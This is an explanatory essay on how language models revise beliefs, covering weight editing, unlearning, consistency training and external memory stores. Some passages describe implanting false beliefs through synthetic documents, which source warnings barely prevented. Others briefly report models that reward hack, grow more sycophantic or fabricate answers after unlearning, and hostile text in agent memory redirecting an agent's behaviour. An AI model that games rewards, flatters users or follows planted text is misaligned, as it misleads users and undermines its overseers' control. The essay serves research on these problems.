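Changing what a model says about Ada in every conversation requires changing its weights. Model editing tries to do this one fact at a time. As Hase and colleagues describe it, an edit starts from a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Ada", "studied at" and "Westbrook". It then changes the weights until the model completes "Ada studied at" with "Westbrook" instead of "Northfield".

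### How an edit works

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, treats one matrix W in a feed-forward layer as a lookup table. The vector that enters the matrix is a key k, and the vector that comes out is a value v = Wk. At the last token of Ada's name, the key roughly identifies her, and the value carries information about her that later layers can use. The method has four steps:

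1. Find the layer. Researchers add noise to the subject's name until the model can no longer answer, then restore the original internal vectors one at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. They do this once for each model, not once for each fact.
2. Find the key k\* by averaging the vectors that enter W at the last token of "Ada" in several short texts.
3. Find a value v\* that makes the model answer "Westbrook" when it replaces the layer's usual output. Gradient descent does this by adjusting v\* in small steps.
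4. Change the matrix so that k\* produces v\*:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)uᵀ, where u·k\* = 1

Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. Any other key k now produces Wk + (u·k)(v\* − Wk\*), so the side effects depend on u·k. If u·k is 0.3 for Ben's key, Ben's value moves by 30% of the change made to Ada's, and if it is 0, Ben's value stays the same at this layer. ROME therefore picks the u that minimizes the average of (u·k)² over a large sample of keys from ordinary text. AlphaEdit, a later method, restricts the change to directions in which the keys of other facts have almost no component.

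Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, freezes W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, BA. At rank one, B is a single column and A a single row, so the change has the same form as ROME's. Unlike ROME, LoRA learns both B and A directly by gradient descent, adjusting them to raise the probability of "Westbrook" after "Ada studied at". For a matrix of 512 by 2,048 weights, it learns 2,560 numbers instead of about a million.

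Researchers usually score edits on three properties, which *The Mirage of Model Editing* calls reliability, generalisation and locality. Each has a rough counterpart in belief revision.

| Score | What it measures | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Whether the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt | Success |
| Generalisation | Whether it also gives the right answer to rewordings and related questions | Closure under consequence |
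| Locality | Whether its answers about unrelated facts stay the same | Minimal change |

The match is loosest between generalisation and closure. Closure covers everything that follows from the agent's beliefs, but Slocum and colleagues note that earlier tests mostly checked direct recall and simple logical implications.

### An exact test

To test generalisation properly, one has to know what the model should believe after the edit, which is often hard to determine. Even experts might disagree, for example, about how likely a newly discovered species is to be venomous if it turns out to be a vertebrate. Hase and colleagues avoided this problem by building a world where they could calculate the answer.

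The researchers took 100,000 facts from Wikidata and made people's occupations depend on where they had studied and their citizenship on where they were born. They then generated ten noisy sentences for each fact, at least six of which gave the most likely answer, and trained a model with 83 million parameters on the resulting text. The model memorised over 90% of the facts. To calculate the correct credences before and after each of 5,000 edits, they used a Bayesian reasoner that counted the same sentences and applied the Dirichlet rule. For each edit, they gave the reasoner just enough new evidence to raise its credence in the new fact to at least 0.95.

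The researchers edited the model with rank-one LoRA, using 40 training steps per edit. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the Bayesian reasoner's. The last two columns cover only the edits that should have changed the answer about a downstream fact, such as the person's occupation.

| Fact tested | All edits: before | All edits: after | Downstream answer should change: before | Downstream answer should change: after |
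|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| A downstream fact about the same subject | 93% | 76% | 97% | 1% |
| The same relation for another subject | 92% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| A different relation for another subject | 92% | 92% | 98% | 98% |

A model that kept all its old answers about downstream facts would show much the same fall from 97% to 1%, because those answers were right before the edit and wrong after it. The fall therefore does not mean that the edit damaged the model's knowledge of occupations. In one example, an edit changed the writer Grace Stone Coates's university to one whose graduates were most often politicians, but the model still gave her occupation as Hollywood producer. These edits would have scored almost perfectly on tests of reliability and locality alone.

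Dalal's method makes the same mistake about Ada's profession. AGM allows this because closure covers only what follows with certainty, and a degree from Northfield may make engineering more likely without making it certain. The Bayesian standard does not allow keeping the old answer.

The edited model also failed a simpler test: it completed the sentence about Coates with the new university but did not accept the statement that this sentence was true. Across all edits, the average gap between the probability of a completion and that of the matching "true" statement rose from 0.40 to 0.52. This looks like a failure of Closure, though much of the gap existed before the edits. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their small model had not learned what words like "and" and "not" mean, and that a larger one might do better.

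Edits that corrected the model's mistakes lowered downstream accuracy from 100% to 97%. The model already had the right downstream answers, so none needed updating. Most editing research instead turns true answers into false ones, although people who edit models in practice will usually want to correct errors. Earlier work by Hase and others found that inserting falsehoods is easier than correcting mistakes.

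### What should an edit change?

It may be unclear what a perfect edit would do outside an artificial world, partly because the right response to new information depends on background beliefs. Suppose that every raven you have seen is black and only one object in the world remains unobserved. Learning that it is a green apple proves that all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain, seeing the apple is almost no evidence for this. So when an edited model draws a strange conclusion, the edit may have failed, or the model may have reasoned correctly from unusual beliefs. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked which of these had happened.

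Many edits also fit several possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both could be American, both could be Canadian, or something else could be true. An AGM agent would use a plausibility ranking of worlds to decide, but nobody has written one for a language model. It is even harder to say what else would be true if the moon were made of cheese.

An edit usually comes without a source. "The Space Needle is in London" might be a correction from a reliable register or a joke, and a Bayesian would respond differently to each. This raises the question of whether a model should accept every edit. Developers want to be able to correct any belief, however firmly the model holds it, and AGM's Success postulate suits that aim. They also want models to resist false claims from users and fine-tuning that would remove safeguards, for which credibility-limited revision is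 a better fit.

ROME's formula guarantees that the edited key produces the new value, but the method never compares the new claim with the evidence for the old one. Whoever runs the edit therefore has to judge the claim beforehand. This is acceptable for a correction from a trusted developer, but an automatic pipeline that turned web pages into edits would need another way to reject bad edits.

The objection most relevant to the experiment is that pretraining uses a fixed body of text and never requires a model to revise its view of the world as new facts arrive. Hase and colleagues see no reason to expect a few more steps of next-token training on one sentence to trigger rational revision. They also leave open whether a language model is an agent with beliefs to revise.

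### Training on documents from a false world

Synthetic document fine-tuning gives the model much more to learn from than one sentence. Slocum and colleagues first write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then generates about 40,000 documents from that world, such as news articles and textbook passages, and revises them. The researchers fine-tune the target model on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For each claim, the synthetic documents contain about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80.

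This partly answers the objection about possible worlds, because the description can identify which world is meant. For example, a description of a world where gravity follows an inverse cube law can specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length.

The researchers compared this method with prompting and AlphaEdit on 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions and used the best. For AlphaEdit, they broke each description into single-sentence edits. The claims fell into four groups:

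- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025
- false but conceivable earlier events, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival league
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- egregious errors, such as the inverse cube law

| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
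|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the claim in indirectly related tasks | Usually | Seldom | Usually, less often for egregious claims |
| Keeps the claim under challenge | Often gives it up | Seldom | Usually, except for some egregious claims |
| A standard truth probe rates the claim as true | Usually, except for the most egregious claims | Seldom | Usually, except for the most egregious claims |

The challenges included telling the model that somebody had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept to the false claim. In a separate test, giving Qwen3 32B more time to reason did not help it recover the truth, and it switched between the true and false claims partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

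AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage because it links one subject to one object, and these claims were whole stories. Short edits lost the connections between facts. Longer edits blurred the key, which is the vector at the subject's last token, because that vector also carries information about the words before it. Using more rewordings of each fact did not help. The comparison therefore shows that this kind of edit cannot easily implant a complex claim, but it is weaker evidence about how well such an edit can correct a single date.

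Success depended heavily on how plausible the claim was beforehand. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in success on most tests. This resembles entrenchment, where the firmest beliefs are the hardest to displace. One model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Under the earlier definition, the model's acceptance of the law is too unstable to count as a belief, but many of the more plausible claims do seem to qualify.

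Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter probe on Llama 3.1 8B, searching for any direction in the model's vectors that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. The probe missed all of the false claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events, but it detected most of the others. The model may not have disbelieved even the claims that the probe detected, because the probe may have picked up on the style of the documents used to implant them, which used words of surprise more often than web pages do.

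Variety in the documents mattered most for indirect tasks. Models trained only on paraphrases of the description answered direct questions about as well, but used the claim much less in related reasoning. This may explain why single-sentence edits do so badly on downstream facts. The variety also makes the successes harder to interpret, because the documents state some of the claim's implications, so a model may have read a consequence instead of working it out.

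Information about the source had little effect. Replacing invented institutions with respected real ones made no difference. A warning at the top of each document that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false reduced belief only in the egregious claims. The original model could recognise these documents as untrustworthy when asked, but it still learned from them. The only method that reliably prevented belief was training on conversations in which the model was told to *pretend* that the claim was true. Adding information about a document's source therefore does not ensure that it will affect what the model learns from the document.

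*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that checking for an implanted belief is much like checking for any other, so a model that appears to hold one may be role-playing or responding to context. A belief that passes such tests may also fail to have the effect its designers want. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapts the same tests to beliefs about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). It reports that models that learned to reward hack still became misaligned more broadly despite the synthetic documents.

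### Changes nobody asked for

A minimal revision would leave the model's other beliefs unchanged. But training on synthetic documents can make a model too ready to believe in things the documents never mention. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) call this reality drift in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. They trained Qwen3 14B on documents describing hidden behaviours of an AI model, such as a concern for animal welfare. Afterwards, it gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%, and the Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner* a 53% chance, up from 3%.

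They propose *grafting* as a remedy. Instead of training the finished assistant, they train the pretrained model it came from, record how the weights change, and add that change to the assistant's weights. The table shows the results for five false claims, with all scores out of 100. For the third column, the model gives the probability that various things are real, and the score is the gap between its probabilities for real things and for invented ones. The last column measures how strongly the model prefers one option to another across many pairs.

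| Version of Qwen3 14B | Belief in the false claims | General abilities | Real–invented gap | Strength of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Assistant trained on the documents | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| The same, stopped earlier | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

The model in the third row believes the false claims about as strongly as the grafted one, so the two can be compared fairly. Grafting still does some damage, but far less. In another experiment, Nutter and colleagues put documents about animal welfare into training before the model became an assistant. It came to believe in the invented entities in those documents, while its belief in other made-up ones rose by only 5 points. A model can evidently acquire a false belief without much drift, so the drift seems to come largely from training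 a finished assistant on such documents.

Narrow training also leaves traces in how a model processes unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 finetuned models with their originals. Of the finetuned models, 20 had learned false claims from synthetic documents. The researchers recorded each pair's internal vectors on the first five tokens of 10,000 random texts and averaged the differences. Converting these averages into words often revealed the topic of the training. For a model trained on false baking advice, the words included "culinary".

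An AI agent with access to these differences identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without them did so for 39%, even though it could ask each model 50 questions. When the researchers removed the difference from three models' vectors, all three became worse at predicting their training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The models had apparently learned to predict the implanted subject in every kind of text.

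Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data mostly removed the traces, though in one small model it also weakened the false belief. Slocum and colleagues include such pages and also start each synthetic document with a short tag, which the model sees but does not learn to write. Their models still brought up the implanted subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

### One edit after another

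A model in use would need many corrections, and early editing methods could not handle them. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports that on a set of hard cases, nearly all methods made the model collapse in fewer than 60 edits. MEMIT avoided collapse but succeeded on only 23 of 107 edits. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) found that most methods could make only dozens of edits before performance suffered, while a few could make thousands. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested runs of up to 1,000 edits and found that the average reliability was 9.3% for all methods except one, which reached 40.5%.

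One explanation is that the side effects of edits accumulate. A weight matrix stretches some directions much more than others, and *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) finds that repeated edits gradually distort the directions it stretches most, which are crucial to the model's general abilities. Filtering out the parts of each edit that interfere with these directions reduces the damage.

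Newer methods hold up over more edits. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts. In its examples, both early and recent edits to an 8-billion-parameter model survive a run of 20,000. Other methods often produced garbled text or lost edits, especially early ones. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute the durability of recent methods to a shared step that rescales each edit using running statistics from earlier ones. Removing this step causes immediate collapse. When it is kept, early edits can even help later ones succeed. But progress is uneven. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) presents a method designed for several facts about the same subject, and its overall score on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

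An agent that learns a series of compatible facts has no reason to give up earlier ones as it learns more. Losing early edits is therefore a storage failure, and in this respect worse than amnesic revision, which discards old beliefs only when something contradicts them. But a method could keep all 20,000 edits without updating any of the facts that depend on them, so retaining edits is separate from revising beliefs.

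### Removing a belief without planting its opposite

AGM revision first removes N, the belief that Ada studied at Northfield, and then adds ¬N. Model editing has no separate removal step, which AGM calls contraction. It raises the probability of "Westbrook", which lowers the probability of "Northfield" only because the probabilities must add up to 1. Contraction alone would leave the model with no belief about where Ada studied.

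The nearest counterpart to contraction is machine unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The only sure way to do this is to retrain the model without that data, which *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls computationally infeasible for large models. Even retraining would differ from contraction. If somebody removed one web page about Ada but ten others still named Northfield, the retrained model would still believe N. Removing a page is more like withdrawing one justification from a truth maintenance system.

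Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, count a fact as removed when the model's answers are about as uncertain, measured by entropy, as if the fact had never been in its training data. They argue that many methods instead hide a fact behind false ones. One method they tested, WHP+, trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name substituted for theirs. After this training, the model gave New York as the birthplace of the Italian writer Benedetto Varchi.

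Their own method generates 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about a person and trains the model to give every option the same probability. It uses questions about other people to preserve the model's other knowledge. They tested both methods on ten people with Llama 3.1 8B. The last column covers related questions that the model should still be able to answer, such as where a person's birthplace is located.

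| Model | Declines open questions | Correct on multiple choice (chance: 20%) | Entropy over five options (maximum: 1.61) | Correct on related questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 74% | 0.18 | 77% |
| WHP+ | 9% | 37% | 1.10 | 73% |
| Equal probabilities | 93% | 19% | 1.61 | 63% |

Equalising the probabilities comes much closer to contraction, because it leaves the model undecided without replacing the true answer with a false one. Some signs of the old knowledge may remain. When the researchers forced the model to answer yes or no, it said yes to 78% of true answers and to 58% to 75% of false ones, depending on the question set. Sun and colleagues point out that a name alone can hint at someone's nationality, which might explain part of the difference.

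A model that had never read about the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach could still guess from his name that he was more likely to come from Germany than from Brazil. Equal probabilities rule out this guess, so the method may remove more than the definition requires. Sun and colleagues did not train a model without the facts for comparison. Their method also removes everything about a person at once and damages related knowledge. AGM contraction by "Wattenbach was born in Rantzau" should preserve the agent's beliefs about his career as far as possible, but this experiment did not test such a narrow removal.

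A model that answers "I don't know" may also still have the information. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) tests for this by replacing that option in a multiple-choice question with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California. A model that still picks the option has learned to choose a position on the list, not to express uncertainty. The paper also classes made-up answers as dishonest, since they mislead users more than admitting uncertainty would. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scores true recall, plausible falsehoods and unrelated fabrication separately, because a single measure of forgetting would treat the last two as equally successful.

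Researchers also test removal by trying to reverse it. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its method had the best result of eight on one test of forgetting, but did worse after one pass of training on the forgotten material. A model that had never seen the material would also learn something from one pass, so this does not prove that the knowledge was still there. A fairer test would train both models on the same material and compare how quickly they learn it.

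## How can a system be built to keep track of contradictions?

Editing a model's weights leaves no record of the old claim, where it came from or which conclusions depended on it. Engineers who want such a record can connect the model to a logic that tolerates contradictions, or keep the claims in a separate store. They can also train the model to contradict itself less often.

### Asking about support and refutation separately

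Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, built a working version of Belnap's computer with a language model as its informant. A separate program does the reasoning. When it needs information about a simple claim, such as "Valium is a sedative", it asks the model two questions: can it verify the claim, and can it refute it? The program samples several replies to each question and takes the majority. The two results form a pair, which the paper calls a generalised truth value:

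| | Model cannot refute the claim | Model refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Model verifies the claim** | True only | Both |
| **Model cannot verify the claim** | Neither | False only |

Each half of the pair can also be "undefined" if the model times out or doesn't follow the instructions, but this never happened in 14,400 evaluations. The program saves the first pair it gets for each claim and reuses it, because a proof would make no sense if a premise changed value halfway through.

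The reasoning follows AC, a paraconsistent logic that Richard Angell devised. A proof method is sound if it proves only what follows from the premises, and complete if it can prove everything that does. Allen and colleagues show that AC's proof method remains sound and complete when a language model supplies the truth values. The model's saved replies form an ordinary assignment of truth values, and any such assignment could come from saved replies, so the same inferences are valid. The guarantee would therefore hold even if the model replied at random. It concerns whether conclusions follow from the premises, not whether the premises are true.

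The researchers tested the accuracy of the replies on 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two collections, GPQA (graduate-level science) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Half the answers were wrong. They compared the two-question method with simply asking whether an answer was true or false. The F1 scores in the table combine the share of a model's verdicts that are right with the share of the true and false answers it correctly identifies.

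| Collection | Models | One question: F1 | Two questions: F1 | Two questions: share with a definite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Larger | 0.63 | 0.70 | 59% |
| GPQA | Smaller | 0.56 | 0.61 | 50% |
| SimpleQA | Larger | 0.66 | 0.74 | 58% |
| SimpleQA | Smaller | 0.57 | 0.62 | 50% |

The comparison favours the two-question method, because its score covers only the claims on which it gave a definite verdict, while the one-question method had to give a verdict on every claim. A fairer test would exclude the one-question method's least confident verdicts. Asking two questions took nearly three times as long and used about twice as many tokens. The six models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

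The meaning of "both" is also unclear here. Allen and colleagues treat it as a sign of real inconsistency in what the model has learned. But on SimpleQA, the GPT models gave "both" for 59% of claims and almost never gave "neither", while the Claude models gave "both" for 20% and "neither" for 30%. A model that tends to find support for any claim it is asked to support, and objections to any claim it is asked to refute, would produce "both" even where its training data agreed. Conflicts can also show up as "neither", which for Belnap would mean that the computer had been told nothing about the claim. Asked whether America was discovered in 1492, a model replied that it could neither verify nor refute this, because accounts differ on who discovered it.

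The method looks more useful for finding errors in a database. The researchers entered 28 rules and 200 facts about medicines, and deliberately made some of the rules false, such as one that classed benzodiazepines as non-addictive. The program derived 712 further claims and found 92 conflicts with the model's replies, including one for each of the 25 opioids that a rule had classed as non-addictive. An ordinary consistency check cannot find a false rule if nothing else in the database contradicts it. The run took 760 seconds, nearly all of it spent on calls to the model, six for each new claim. Deriving the claims took 0.006 seconds.

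The model would be less help with Ada, unless she is famous. It has no information about private individuals, so it should reply "neither". Allen and colleagues suggest supplying relevant documents with each question, but those documents may conflict with each other.

### Training a model not to contradict itself

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, proposed a loss that penalises a model for breaking logical rules, and tested it more widely in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2025). Take the rule N→E, that Ada is an engineer if she studied at Northfield. Let p be the probability that the model answers "yes" to N and q the probability that it answers "yes" to E. Treating the two answers as independent, the model breaks the rule with probability p(1 − q), so

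loss = −log [1 − p(1 − q)]

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.4, the loss is 0.78 (using natural logarithms). Raising q to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.09, and lowering p to 0.1 instead reduces it to 0.06. The rule alone therefore does not determine whether the model should accept E or give up N, which is the usual problem in belief revision. The researchers solve this with a database of trusted facts. If N is in the database, the model has to satisfy both N and N→E. The loss becomes −log(pq), which is zero only if the model accepts both N and E.

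Llama 2 7B was trained on facts and rules about everyday things, such as birds and flowers, and tested on facts left out of training. The last two columns of the table show how often its answers were consistent with what its other answers implied, and how often it gave opposite answers to a claim and its negation.

| Training | Factual accuracy (F1) | Respects implications | Distinguishes a claim from its negation |
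|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on facts | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Loss for implications | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Loss for implications and negations | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

In the third row, the model learned to respect implications almost perfectly but gave the same answer to a claim and its negation 99% of the time. Learning one kind of consistency did not produce the other, so developers have to know in advance which kinds of rule matter. Transfer to new subjects was also uneven. After training on six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, the model was much more accurate about 432 narrower ones (F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.72), but its score for applying implications in reverse, from "not E" to "not N", fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

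Instead of training the model, a system can use a solver to correct the model's answers each time. In a test on a smaller model with 770 million parameters, a solver called ConCoRD raised the consistency score from 0.83 to 0.91, while training raised it to 0.99. The trained model also finished the test faster, in 2,405 seconds compared with 3,669 with the solver. Training only has to be done once, though computing the loss can be very slow for complicated rules. Calanzone and colleagues speed this up by converting each rule into a compact circuit, which took 2.5 milliseconds per rule in their experiments.

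The loss does not suit cases of real uncertainty. Suppose the evidence shows that N and E are either both true or both false, but favors neither possibility. Credences of 0.5 in each are then coherent. But the formula treats the answers as independent and gives a loss of 0.29, which falls to zero only if the model becomes certain that N is false or that E is true. Conflicting entries in the trusted database also cause problems. If N and ¬N are separate entries, the total loss is lowest at p = 0.5, so the model ends up undecided. If a single constraint joins them, no answer can satisfy it and the loss is infinite.

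Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want to make consistency a general aim of training. Their method samples a model's answers to related prompts and scores them together, often with a language model as the judge. It can cover logical rules, rewordings of a question, and changes in the user's stated opinion. They acknowledge that a model could avoid contradictions by never committing to anything, so they would combine the method with ordinary training that rewards helpful, specific answers. They also warn that the method could make models too rigid where context should matter.

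Making a model more consistent does not necessarily make it more truthful or better behaved. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models to act in line with the rules they state, which a model can do by changing its behaviour or by relaxing the rule. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested several methods on models deliberately given particular flaws. The training reduced some of the less stable flaws, such as reward hacking, but made sycophancy worse. This resembles Krestnikov's finding that the truth lost its advantage once errors followed a consistent rule.

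### Keeping the claims outside the model

The last design stores claims in a database, with their sources, dates and reasons, and the language model answers from it. Suppose the database holds the first four entries below when a letter arrives from Northfield's registrar.

| Entry | Claim | Source or reason | Status before the letter | Status after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada studied at Northfield | Her CV, 2021 | Accepted | Rejected |
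| 2 | Northfield graduates are engineers | Prospectus, 2019 | Accepted | Accepted |
| 3 | Ada is an engineer | Entries 1 and 2 | Accepted | Unsupported |
| 4 | Ben was born in Lima | Birth certificate | Accepted | Accepted |
| 5 | Ada did not study at Northfield | Registrar, 2026 | – | Accepted |

Once a person or a rule has decided to trust the registrar over the CV, a truth maintenance program follows the recorded reasons, withdraws entry 3 and leaves entry 4 in place. If the records are correct, it also avoids dropping an answer that still has support, a mistake that language models often made in Park and colleagues' experiments.

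Several recent memory systems for AI agents use parts of this design. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) criticizes most existing systems for either silently overwriting a fact or accumulating contradictions when a user corrects it. Its system records each claim's origin, the evidence for it and a degree of belief. *MoM* (2026) separates a record of what currently holds from a ledger of where the information came from. *PACMI* (2026) describes its system as truth maintenance for memories written in ordinary language.

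Almeida and Casals propose using AGM to specify how such a store should behave and truth maintenance to implement it. To remove a claim E, the program traces every recorded derivation of E back to its assumptions. It discards any assumptions that a derivation did not need, which leaves the kernels, the minimal sets that imply E. It then removes at least one claim from each kernel. The records show which claims support which, but not which claim to give up. One option is to protect claims with more justifications, but that would favour a claim that five websites had copied from one another. Users could also specify which claims they would rather keep, or the program could learn these preferences.

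The evidence for this design is mostly indirect. Almeida and Casals call their proposal a hypothesis and note that nobody has systematically compared truth maintenance with modern solvers and AGM programs. They expect truth maintenance to do well when claims have few connections and solvers to do better when they have many. *Agent Zero Memory* reports tests on LongMemEval and LoCoMo, which score answers to questions about long conversations. A good score on these would not show that a system withdraws the right conclusions after a correction.

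Correcting the store may also leave errors elsewhere in the system. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that an agent's beliefs may be spread across its memory, retrieved text, accumulated summaries and the model's weights. If last month's summary calls Ada "an engineer from Northfield", that summary has to be corrected too. A language model that fills the store can also misread a document or record the wrong reason for a conclusion.

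The designs require work at different times. Using a model as an informant takes several calls for every new claim, training takes a great deal of work once, and a store needs work whenever a claim arrives or changes. The designs can also be combined, so that a store could hold the claims about Ada, for example, while a model checked the general rules.

### Why not check everything?

Whichever design one chooses, it would be reassuring to check that all the accepted claims are consistent. Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024), in *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, give a small example of why this is difficult:

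- The earth is flat.
- The earth has a blue sky.
- Flat planets have red skies.

These claims, like N, N→E and ¬E, conflict only when all three are taken together (assuming that a sky has only one colour), so comparing them in pairs would miss the conflict. Checking every group of three would catch it but would miss conflicts that involve more claims. For example, if the claims are that Ada is older than Ben, Ben is older than Carl, Carl is older than Dora and Dora is older than Ada, any three are compatible but all four together are not. Such chains can be any length, so no fixed group size is enough to catch every conflict.

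Larger groups also quickly become too expensive. The medicines database contained 940 claims after the program had derived the new ones. At 0.11 seconds per call to a model, roughly the speed in that experiment, checking them one group at a time would take:

| Group size | Number of groups | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 441,330 | 13 hours |
| 3 | 138 million | 176 days |
| 4 | 32 billion | 113 years |

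A solver can check all the claims at once if somebody translates them into logical formulas. It looks for a possible world in which every formula is true. Testing one world is quick, but 100 atomic sentences allow 2¹⁰⁰ worlds. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case. Solvers handle many large practical problems well, but they are not guaranteed to be fast on every database. The translation can also introduce errors.

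A system can save computation by checking a new claim only against connected claims, such as those about the same person or with a shared justification. Huntsman and colleagues propose a mathematical framework for combining these local checks, and stress that somebody must choose which groups of claims to test. If too many claims are connected, checking becomes infeasible again. If a connection is missing, perhaps because one document calls Ada "Dr Lee", the system may never compare the claims that conflict.

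### Matching the treatment to the cause

How a system should respond to a conflict depends on whether the conflict comes from error, change, ambiguity or dispute. Even the best model in Khatri and colleagues' tests often got the cause wrong, so a system should be able to undo the way it handled a conflict.

If one source is wrong, the system should reject the false claim and withdraw whatever depended on it. But it might reject the true claim instead. The registrar's letter might be forged, and *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* warns that hostile text in an agent's memory can redirect its behaviour long afterwards. Marking a claim as rejected, rather than deleting it, makes a wrong rejection easier to reverse and helps the system recognise a false claim when another website repeats it.

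When claims conflict because the world has changed, the system should attach a date to each one. But many documents have no date, or give only the date of publication, which may be years after the events they describe. Dating can also preserve an error. If Ada had studied at Northfield by 2021, that will always be true, so a claim from 2026 that she never studied there cannot reflect a change in the world. One of the two claims must be false, and adding dates would keep both.

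If a name is ambiguous, the system can ask which Ada the user means or create separate entries for two people. But separate entries can make any contradiction about Ada disappear, even when there is only one Ada. The system should therefore look for independent evidence of a second person, such as a different birth date, though that could also be a typing error. Asking takes up the user's time, and a user who has never heard of a second Ada may not know how to answer.

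In a real dispute, the system should attribute each claim to its source so it can keep both. But an employer who reads both claims still doesn't know whether Ada studied at Northfield, and a system that attributed every claim would never contradict itself but would never settle anything either. Attribution can also make a simple mistake look like an open question. If two biographers disagree because one misread the university's register, the system should check the register instead of reporting both claims.
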